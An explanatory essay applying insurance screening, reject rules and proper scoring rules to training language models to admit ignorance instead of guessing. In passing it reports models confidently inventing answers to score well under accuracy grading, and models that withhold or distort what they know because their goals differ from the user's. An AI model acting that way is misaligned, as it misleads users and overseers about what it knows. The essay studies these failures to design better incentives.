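# Incentive contracts that make unreliable AI advisers admit ignorance

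## Advisers, hidden knowledge and contracts

When a user asks a language model for an obscure date, the model can name one or say it does not know. If it names one, the user usually cannot tell whether the model knew it or guessed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, with nothing to mark any of them as a guess. The birthday is in autumn. *EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built from many kinds of unanswerable question, on which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained (declined to answer).

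Economists have spent half a century studying a more general version of this problem, in which one party knows something that another needs and has a reason to misreport it. A common remedy, called screening, is to offer a choice of contracts instead of asking directly, with terms that lead informed and uninformed people to choose differently. For language models, screening would mean a training reward, or a rule for using the model, under which a model that lacks an answer does better by admitting it.

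### A menu of insurance policies

Insurance is the textbook case of hidden knowledge, and *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) set out the theory. Customers know how likely they are to have an accident, and the insurer does not. Asking them doesn't help if those who call themselves careful pay less, because risky customers will then say they are careful too.

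The principal sets the terms, and the agent responds to them. In insurance, the insurer is the principal and the customer is the agent. When the principal is buying advice, the agent is the adviser. A contract fixes in advance who pays what in each event that both sides can observe. The agent's type is what the agent privately knows and the principal would like to know. For a customer, it is the probability of an accident.

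The numbers that follow adapt an example from the lecture notes of Border (2020), in *Adverse selection in insurance markets*. Every customer has $10,000 and may lose $7,000 of it. High-risk customers suffer the loss with probability 1/2, low-risk customers with probability 3/10. All of them dislike risk equally (their utility is the logarithm of their wealth). The insurer offers everyone the same menu, meaning a set of contracts from which the customer picks one:

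- Full cover costs $3,500 and has no deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears.
- Basic cover costs $600 and has a deductible of $5,000, so it pays out only $2,000.

A high-risk customer who takes basic cover ends up with $9,400 or $4,400, each with probability 1/2. Under logarithmic utility, the customer values this gamble the same as a certain amount of about $6,430, the square root of 9,400 × 4,400. The table lists the equivalent certain amount for each choice.

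| Customer | Full cover | Basic cover | No insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | $6,500 | $6,430 | $5,480 |
| Low-risk | $6,500 | $7,490 | $6,970 |

Each type of customer does best by choosing the policy meant for it (full cover for high-risk customers and basic cover for low-risk ones), so the menu is incentive compatible. It also meets the participation constraint, because each type does at least as well with its policy as with none. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types choose different policies, so the choice reveals a customer's type. The insurer breaks even on both policies (half of $7,000 is $3,500, and three tenths of $2,000 is $600).

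The deductible separates high-risk from low-risk customers, but only if it is large enough. Under the same deductible, a high-risk customer expects to pay $2,500 and a low-risk customer only $1,500. If the deductible were $4,000 and the break-even premium $900, basic cover would be worth about $6,810 to high-risk customers. They would all switch to it, the insurer would lose $600 on each of them, and it could no longer tell the two groups apart by their choice of policy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes an equilibrium deductible that "barely scares away" the high-risk customers. In this example, that deductible is about $4,830.

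In a pooling equilibrium, every type makes the same choice. Suppose two customers in five are high-risk and the insurer sells only full cover, at the average break-even price of $2,660. Everyone keeps $7,340 and prefers that to no insurance, so the insurer learns nothing about who is high-risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that such an arrangement cannot survive competition. A rival could offer basic cover for $650, attract the low-risk customers at a profit, and leave the first insurer with only the high-risk ones, at a loss of $840 each. A developer training a model has no such rival inside the training run, so pooling can persist there.

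Screening also involves a loss. An insurer that could see each customer's type would sell low-risk customers full cover for $2,100, leaving them with a certain $7,900. The menu leaves them with the equivalent of $7,490, and high-risk customers gain nothing from the difference. Rothschild and Stiglitz remark that everyone could be better off if high-risk customers admitted their risk. In other settings the principal bears the loss. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which uses menus to draw out private beliefs, shows that a separating menu always costs the principal more than a single basic contract, though careful design can make the extra cost as small as one likes. With advice, the principal would probably lose some good answers, because an adviser facing a penalty for errors will sometimes withhold an answer that would have been right.

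### Two kinds of ignorance

When the principal is buying advice, the adviser's type is how much it knows. That can mean two rather different things.

An adviser may be uninformed about a subject in general, like a consultant who offers to answer questions about Ottoman history but has never studied it. The principal wants such an adviser, called a pretender, to turn the contract down. The terms should therefore satisfy the participation constraint only for real experts.

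An adviser may also know a great deal but not the answer to a particular question. A historian of the Ottoman Empire may have no idea when a minor treaty was signed. The principal wants this adviser to accept the contract, answer most questions and abstain on the treaty. Here the adviser's type changes from one question to the next, and the menu has two items, answering and abstaining. A track record helps the principal screen out advisers who only pretend to be experts, but it helps much less in identifying the questions a real expert can't answer. A principal who knows that the historian is right 95 times in 100 still doesn't know whether the date of the treaty is one of the other five.

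Language models mostly resemble the historian. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, but do badly on dates that appeared only once in their training data, in somebody's obituary. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and scores 67 overall. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered, so even this model gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

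Some of those wrong answers may not have been guesses, because two other failures look the same from outside. One is lying, where the adviser knows the date but gives a different one. Credit for admitting ignorance doesn't prevent this, since the adviser isn't ignorant, and could make matters worse by rewarding it for saying "I don't know" when it does know. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) covers this sort of case, in which a model acting as an agent withholds or distorts what it has found because its goals differ from the principal's. An adviser can guess without any hidden goal, simply to get a good score.

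The other failure is being unaware of one's own ignorance. Screening sorts people by what they believe about themselves, so an adviser who is sure of a wrong date will choose the same contract as one who is sure of a right date. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledge making a "bald assumption" that customers know their own accident probabilities. A high-risk driver who sincerely believed their probability was 3/10 would buy basic cover, and the insurer would lose money even though nobody had lied.

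The evidence on how far models meet that assumption is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right. But when Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on factual questions with heavy stated penalties for errors, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

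Repeating the question gives a partial check. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge, and that are arbitrary or contradict one another across attempts. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave fit that description. A model with a firm false belief would more likely have repeated one wrong date. Confabulation is more hopeful for contract design than a firm false belief, because the model's behaviour shows uncertainty that a reward might teach it to act on.

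### How training stands in for payment

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the words that actually came next more probable. The model learns regularities such as spelling and grammar well because they recur constantly, but a one-off fact has no pattern to learn. Given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a model at this stage continues with a date even if the right one was not in its training text, because dates usually follow such words. For a simplified version of the problem, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts.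 The effect remains even if developers remove every error from the text and add examples of "I don't know".

Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model answers many prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that compares answers with a key, or a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that this grading model inherits the bias. Suppose a model unsure of a date produces a hundred answers, of which ninety-eight name a date and two admit ignorance. If a few of the dates are right and the grader gives no credit for admitting ignorance, training makes naming a date more common and admitting ignorance rarer.

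The reward thus works like the payment in a contract, with the developer as the principal and the model as the adviser. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws the same analogy. It proposes using mechanism design (the economics of choosing rules so that self-interested choices lead to a good outcome), with possible training environments as the possible contracts. The plainest limit of the analogy is that training can change what an adviser wants, while payment does not. Here, a model "prefers" to abstain only in the sense that training has made abstaining its more likely response in that situation.

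A developer needs a reward under which a model prefers to abstain exactly when it lacks knowledge. The reward must also discourage needless abstention, because a model that says "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood but is useless. OpenAI's published guidance, as Kalai and colleagues report it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A training reward must also specify numerically how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the ranking does not do. Knowledge is also a matter of degree, since a model may have a 90% chance of being right about one date and a 10% chance about another. The correctness probability p is the chance that the adviser's best answer is right. The reward has to make answering the better choice when p is high enough and abstaining the better choice otherwise.

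## Credit for saying "I don't know"

The simplest contract that does this gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away L points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. L is the error penalty. An adviser who answers gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so answering is worth, on average,

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining is worth 0. Answering is better when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

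p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t, the probability of being correct above which answering is better than abstaining. The threshold is 1/2 for a penalty of 1, 3/4 for a penalty of 3, and 9/10 for a penalty of 9. A developer can choose a threshold and calculate the penalty it requires with L = t/(1 − t).

Suppose an adviser faces 100 questions. On 60 of them its best answer has a 95% chance of being right, and on the other 40 only a 25% chance. If it answers everything, it can expect 67 right answers (57 from the first group and 10 from the second) and 33 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 hard questions, it can expect 57 right and 3 wrong. The table gives its expected total score under different penalties.

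| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 34 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −32 | 48 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −230 | 30 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.96 | −725 | −15 | 0 |

With no penalty, the total is just the number of right answers, as in ordinary accuracy grading, and guessing on the hard questions gains 10 points. Abstaining on them gives up those 10 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, which raises the total once L exceeds 1/3. The adviser does best by never answering only if L exceeds 19. Any penalty between 1/3 and 19 therefore produces the same behaviour, so a developer whose questions split this cleanly wouldn't need to choose L with much care. The choice matters more when many questions have a p in the middle.

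### Paying for abstention instead

A developer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so the adviser again answers when p > t. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their 2026 *Nature* article because they find it easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering gives a higher expected score when the adviser is more than 75% likely to be right.

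Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the credit version into the penalty version. A right answer still earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), which is −L. The conversion cannot change which option has the higher average, because it shifts and rescales every score equally. In the example, with t = 0.75, answering everything earns 67 points under the credit version, and abstaining on the hard questions earns 57 + 30 = 87.

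*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On this scale the average score per question has a convenient form:

coverage × (share of given answers that are right − t).

Coverage is the share of questions that the adviser answers. The adviser's score is its coverage multiplied by its accuracy minus the threshold, so the score is above zero only if accuracy is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the adviser that answers only the 60 easy questions scores 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.12, and the one that answers everything scores 1 × (0.67 − 0.75) = −0.08.

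The credit and penalty versions are equivalent for an adviser deciding whether to answer a question, but not for one deciding whether to take the job. Under the credit version, a pretender who abstains on all 100 questions collects 75 points. A principal who paid money this way would attract people who know nothing. The penalty version pays them nothing, but it only works if advisers can be made to bear losses, which limited liability (a cap on those losses) may prevent. The difference matters much less for a model in training, because it cannot turn the contract down.

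People also react to the wording. *Do Students Behave Rationally in Multiple Choice Tests?* (Espinosa and Gardeazabal, 2013) reports that testing specialists treat penalties and rewards for omitted answers as equivalent, but that experiments find students behave differently under the two.

### Chow's rule and school exams

The threshold is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived it for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs such as printed characters into classes and can reject a doubtful input instead of labelling it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of costs. If an error costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c, then labelling an input has an expected cost of 1 − p, and the system should label it when 1 − p < c, that is, when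 p > 1 − c. The rejection cost c is therefore 1 − t, and a penalty of 3 corresponds to a rejection cost of 0.25.

If the system uses the true probabilities, no other rule achieves a lower error rate for the same share of rejections. Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any labels. Suppose the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.76 and the system rejects another 100 inputs. All of them had a p of about 0.75, so about 25 would have been errors. Adding up the errors for every such step from the current threshold to 1 gives the number of errors among the inputs that the system still labels. The same arithmetic shows that, at a threshold of 0.75, the principal loses three right answers for every wrong one that the last few abstentions prevent.

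When c is 0.2, the system only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, so it doesn't need an exact value for p. It makes the same choice at 0.88 as at 0.96. The principal therefore learns little about p from that choice. An adviser that abstains at a threshold of 0.75 may have had a 70% chance of being right or a 5% chance.

Examiners have long used the same contract on students. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. A common penalty on a question with five options is a quarter of a point, which makes a blind guess worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 on average. The confidence threshold for answering is only 0.2, so a student who can rule out a single option should guess. This penalty suits examiners who want to remove luck from the scores, but a principal who will act on the answers usually needs a much higher one.

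Even a modest penalty changes what people do, though not quite as the formula predicts. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment with practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups didn't differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Those who skipped questions also scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge. The formula assumes that an adviser cares only about the average score, but a cautious person will answer only when p is well above t. Reinforcement learning trains models to increase their average reward, so this kind of caution should matter less for them.

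### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set L to zero. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The threshold is then 0, so any chance of being right makes it worth answering.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Game theorists call guessing a dominant strategy, here meaning that it beats abstaining in every such case. Suppose there is a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which is correct. The model's probabilities that each is correct must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. If a model has no information about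 someone's birthday, for example, a random date has an expected score of about 1/365 of a point, and admitting ignorance scores zero.

The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention could earn the point. Some tests violate this assumption by design. For example, one question in a social bias benchmark describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the answer key lists "I don't know" as correct.

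Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how far accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead even though it made nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of just a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order, with GPT-5-mini on 13.9 points per 100 questions and o4-mini on 12.9. (With a penalty of 1, both totals are negative, so a model that always abstained would beat them both.)

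Kalai and colleagues checked how common such grading is by looking at ten benchmarks featured on four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. Two of these, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty fix. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, ranks models mainly by accuracy.

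The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or made-up material. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that an invented answer could still outscore "I don't know", but they did not test the grader.

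The ten benchmarks are a small sample chosen for their influence, and some less prominent tests do give credit for abstaining. Practice has also changed a little. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to L = 1, and *AA-Omniscience* also penalises errors. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests will be enough while the main ones still reward guessing.

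Their argument is weaker on how benchmarks affect models' behaviour. They claim that leaderboard scores affect models indirectly, because developers choose training data, model designs and methods partly by looking at these scores, and so end up favouring models that guess. This is plausible, particularly since a simple consistency check that reduced errors in four frontier models also lowered the accuracy of all four. But the survey covers public tests, and the rewards that developers use in training are mostly private. The survey shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from them.

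### An adviser who is wrong about itself

Adding a penalty corrects the incentive, but the adviser still has to judge its own chances. Suppose the penalty L is 3 and an adviser believes its answer has an 80% chance of being right, but the true chance is 50%. It expects to earn 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it answers. On average it actually earns 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1. The adviser follows its incentives, but the principal still gets an unreliable answer, because the contract elicits what the adviser believes about its knowledge, and that belief is false.

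*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) measures the loss from a bad decision as (1 + L) times the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold. By that measure, this adviser made no mistake, because it answered with a confidence of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75. With the true probability in place of the confidence, the adviser lost 4 × 0.25 = 1 point by answering. An adviser that makes the reverse error, believing its chance of being right is 60% when it is really 90%, will abstain and forgo 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 points.

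The overconfident adviser is realistic. When Kalai and colleagues surveyed Humanity's Last Exam, most models tested on it had calibration errors above 70%. Those models are now old and the questions were exceptionally hard, but a principal most needs an adviser to abstain on hard questions.

A higher penalty helps up to a point. Once L is above 4, the threshold is above 0.8, and the adviser in the example abstains. The principal can also correct for overconfidence if it follows a regular pattern. Suppose that when the adviser believes it has a 92% chance of being right, the true chance is 75%, and that greater confidence always goes with a greater true chance. A principal who wants answers only when the true chance is above 75% can then set L at 11.5, for a threshold of 0.92.

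This fails when the adviser is more overconfident about some subjects than others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. For a language model, the equivalent might be a heavier penalty for wrong answers about obscure birthdays than about capital cities. The developer would have to know in advance which subjects the model is overconfident about. No penalty deters an adviser that is completely certain of a wrong answer, because its expected score, by its own estimate, is the full point whatever L is. Repeated losses might eventually lower its confidence.

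### Choosing the penalty

So far L has been a given number. To choose it, a principal has to compare three outcomes. If a right answer is worth r to the user, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, then

L = (a − w)/(r − a).

The penalty L is what the user loses by getting a wrong answer instead of none, divided by what the user gains by getting a right one. Suppose a right answer saves a student five minutes and a wrong one wastes five. L is 1, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For a pharmacist checking a dose, a right answer may also save five minutes, but a wrong one takes eight hours to put right. L is then 96, and the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above about 0.99. L also rises when a right answer adds little, for instance because the user could easily look it up.

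*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) tested different penalties for errors on a small neural network that diagnosed diabetes and could refer doubtful patients for another test. The penalty for a missed case was twice that for a false alarm, and the penalty for a referral was always 12.5 units. When the penalty for a missed case was 50 units, the best policy referred no one. At 100 units it referred about one patient in six, and at 400 units it referred 70% of those with diabetes and 57% of those without. The test set had fewer than 80 patients, so the exact percentages mean little, but the same network went from never abstaining to abstaining most of the time purely because the penalties for errors increased.

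The network also needed two thresholds, one for each kind of error. Errors in advice differ in severity too, and a single L does not reflect this. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating how many people a lift can carry is worse than making a small mistake in helping a student revise or inventing the expansion of an acronym.

In principle, the threshold can vary with the cost of rejection in each case, as it does in the version of Chow's rule given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). But that cost is hard to determine. A model may receive a question about a drug dose with nothing to indicate whether a pharmacist or a novelist is asking.

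If the developer cannot tell users apart and must set one penalty for everyone, the best choice is the average of their penalties, assuming a right answer is worth the same to each. The value of answering, p − L(1 − p), is linear in L, so only the average matters. Suppose L is 1 for 99 users in 100 and 1,000 for the last one. The average is then about 11 and the threshold about 0.92, so the 99 ordinary users lose every answer with p between 0.5 and 0.92 to protect one person.

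One solution is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. Another is for the model to report its confidence and for each user to set a threshold. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models for the second approach. The user chooses a tolerance for risk, and the method computes the matching threshold from a set of questions and answers. Training rewards confidence scores that let the model answer more questions within that tolerance.

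When nobody can quantify the harm from errors, a principal can limit abstentions directly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that limits how often a classifier may abstain on cases from each class.

A tolerance for errors is easier to state than a penalty, but the two are not interchangeable. The threshold t applies to each answer separately, whereas a tolerance of, say, 10% usually applies to all the answers together. In the example of 100 questions, the adviser gets 5% of the 60 easy ones wrong. If told to answer as many questions as possible while keeping errors below 10%, it could also answer four hard ones, each with only a 25% chance of being right, and expect six errors in 64 answers.

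## Menus of bets and scoring rules

A single error penalty sorts an adviser's answers into those it gives and those it withholds. Human advisers usually convey more than that. A doctor may say that a rash is shingles, or that it is probably shingles, and a contract can treat the two statements differently. Suppose an adviser can choose among three options:

- A firm answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong.
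- A tentative answer earns 0.5 if it is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong.
- Abstaining earns 0.

On average, a firm answer is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 and a tentative one 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5. The tentative answer is better than abstaining when p > 1/2. The firm answer is better than the tentative one when 4p − 3 > p − 0.5, that is, when p > 5/6.

| Correctness probability p | Firm answer | Tentative answer | Abstaining | Best choice |
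|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Tentative |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | Firm |

Without the tentative option, the adviser would answer firmly whenever p was above 3/4 and otherwise stay silent. The tentative option replaces silence when p is between 1/2 and 3/4, and it replaces a firm answer when p is between 3/4 and 5/6. Moving from a tentative answer to a firm one can be treated as a separate bet, which gains another 0.5 if the answer is right and loses another 2.5 if it is wrong. The penalty is five times the gain, so the threshold for this bet is 5/6.

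To give an adviser a reason to answer tentatively, the contract must reduce the loss from a firm answer by a larger proportion than the gain. If it halved both, so that a tentative answer earned 0.5 or lost 1.5, the expected value would be half that of a firm answer at every p. The adviser would then do better to answer firmly when p is above 3/4 and to abstain when p is below 3/4, so it would never have a reason to be tentative.

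### The highest line

Every option in a menu like this pays some amount a for a right answer and some amount b for a wrong one. Its average value is b + (a − b)p, a straight line in p from b at p = 0 to a at p = 1. Abstention is the flat line because it pays the same whatever the truth is.

The adviser picks whichever line is highest at its own p, and G(p) is the value of that choice. In the example, G is 0 up to p = 1/2, then rises with a slope of 1 until p = 5/6 and a slope of 4 after that. As p rises, the adviser only moves to steeper lines, so the slope of G never falls, which means that G is convex.

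Conversely, any convex curve defines a menu. The tangent at each point is the straight line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. Each tangent is a possible contract, and its heights at p = 0 and p = 1 are the pay for a wrong answer and a right one. An adviser with p = 0.7 does best with the tangent that touches the curve at 0.7, because no other tangent is higher at that point. Designing a menu for such an adviser therefore amounts to choosing a convex curve.

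Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove a general version of this result that covers auctions, forecasts and several odder cases. They remark that economists and statisticians had been proving nearly the same theorem in separate literatures. They also show, a little surprisingly, that a principal who knows an adviser is always either 30% or 90% sure has no extra freedom in choosing a scoring scheme. Any scheme that keeps those two types honest can be extended to every p between them.

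### An option for every probability

A menu can have an option for every probability from 0 to 1. Choosing an option then means stating a probability q, and the rule that sets the payment is called a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability p has the highest expected value, and strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected value.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the characterisation, which builds on work by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. Apart from some conditions on infinite scores, a scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is proper if and only if there is a convex function G such that

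pay if right = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q),

pay if wrong = G(q) − qG′(q),

where G′(q) is the slope of G at q. These are just the heights of the tangent at the two edges of the graph. The rule is strictly proper if G is strictly convex, which means that it has no straight stretches. The three-option menu has straight stretches, so it is proper but not strictly proper. An adviser at 0.6 and an adviser at 0.8 make the same choice.

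If G(p) = p², its slope at q is 2q. A right answer then earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer loses q².

| Stated probability q | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

This is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, with one point added for a right answer. The plain version subtracts the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. (Sign conventions vary, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats a score as a loss, so lower is better.) The added point is worth p on average whatever the adviser states, so it doesn't change the incentive to be honest. It makes stating a probability of 0 equivalent to abstaining, because the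 adviser then earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

An adviser whose probability p is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.49 points if it reports 0.7 and 0.45 if it reports 0.9. In general, reporting q instead of p lowers the expected score by (p − q)², so small exaggerations make almost no difference but large ones lower the score substantially.

Some rules that look reasonable don't reward honest probabilities. Suppose the principal pays the adviser the probability it gave to the true outcome, which is q if its answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. An adviser with p = 0.7 can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it tells the truth, but 0.7 if it claims to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the general form of this linear rule, which they say has "intuitive appeal". Paying for accuracy alone is a milder case. That rule is proper, but only because it ignores the stated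 probability, so an adviser loses nothing by claiming certainty.

The logarithmic rule is strictly proper and pays the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what turned out to be true. Its penalties have no limit, and few contracts could enforce that. A wrong answer loses about 4.6 points if stated with 99% confidence, about 6.9 if stated with 99.9% confidence, and infinitely many if stated with certainty.

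### What more options reveal

A scoring rule is also a set of abstention contracts, one for each threshold. Under the quadratic rule, raising the stated probability slightly above q brings a small gain if the answer is right and a small loss if it is wrong. The loss is q/(1 − q) times the gain, which is the error penalty L for a threshold of q. An adviser that states 0.7 in effect accepts every small bet with a threshold below 0.7 and refuses the rest.

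Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events can be broken down in this way, and that they differ only in the weight they give to each threshold. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule puts much more weight near 0 and 1. The ordinary abstention contract puts all its weight at one threshold. The three-option menu has a weight of 1 at 1/2 and a weight of 3 at 5/6, equal to the increases in the slope of G at those points.

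The weights matter because users have different thresholds, such as the student's 0.5 and the pharmacist's 0.99. If the adviser states a confidence of 0.9 along with its answer, the student can use the answer and the pharmacist can look up the dose. A developer who knows where most users' thresholds lie can put most of the weight there, so that misstatements lower the adviser's expected score most where they would change what a user does.

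Bets on a single outcome reveal only one number, no matter how finely graded the menu is. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a drug company that has studied how often its new drug works. If a regulator can test the drug on only one patient, no menu of payments can reveal more than the company's estimate of the chance that the test succeeds, so the regulator can't learn how firm that estimate is. Testing a second patient would let the regulator also elicit the variance of the company's belief.

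Suppose one adviser knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. Both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, so no bet on that toss can tell them apart. A bet on two heads in a row can, because the first adviser gives it a 25% chance and the second gives it 50%. A principal faces the same problem when an adviser is 50% sure of a treaty's date. The adviser may have narrowed it down to two years after careful reading, or may have only a vague impression, and a score for that one answer treats both cases alike.

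### What separation costs

Adding an option never lowers G and usually raises it somewhere. With the three-option menu, an adviser with p = 0.7 earns 0.2 on average, but it would earn nothing if it could only answer firmly or abstain. The largest increase is 0.25, at p = 3/4. If the points are money, the principal pays the increase to find out which answers are tentative.

Economists call the extra payment, averaged over all types, the screening cost. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* found that this cost can be made arbitrarily small. The paper models a regulator and a population of drug companies, each of which privately knows the probability that its drug is useless. Each contract in the regulator's menu sets a fee for running a trial, a reward if the regulator approves the drug, and a standard of evidence for approval. The regulator wants companies with better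 prospects to face a looser standard. Here too, the separating menus correspond exactly to convex curves.

If the regulator offers everyone the same basic contract, its value is a straight line. A separating menu needs a curve, but the curve only has to bend slightly away from that line, enough that each company strictly prefers its own contract by a tiny amount.

In the numerical example, a cheaper menu reduces the penalty for choosing the wrong contract in the same proportion as it reduces the company's extra gain. The basic contract charges 1.3 for a trial and pays 100 on approval, so a company whose drug has an 80% chance of being useless just breaks even, while a company at 20% gains about 2.7. The formulas imply that the most generous menu plotted adds about 0.76 to that gain, and the cheapest adds less than 0.01. If the company at 20% takes the contract meant for one at 30%, it loses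 about 0.03 under the generous menu but only about 0.0003 under the cheapest, which very little carelessness or vanity would outweigh.

The result also assumes that companies care only about expected money and know their own prospects. The regulator must know how likely the trial is to detect a drug that works, and must be free to set the fee, the reward and the standard. When the market fixes the reward, only one separating menu is left, its cost can't be made small, and it may not separate every type. In one example, that menu works only for companies whose drug has at least a 33% chance of being useless. So separation is cheap under favourable conditions, which I would not assume for advice in general.

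### Paying an adviser to find out

A strongly curved G costs more, but it also gives the adviser a reason to learn. Suppose an adviser has to say how likely a statement is to be true. Its estimate starts at 50%, and some research would move it to either 30% or 70%. The research is worth the average of G(0.3) and G(0.7), minus G(0.5). If G is straight between 0.3 and 0.7, the difference is zero and the adviser won't do the research.

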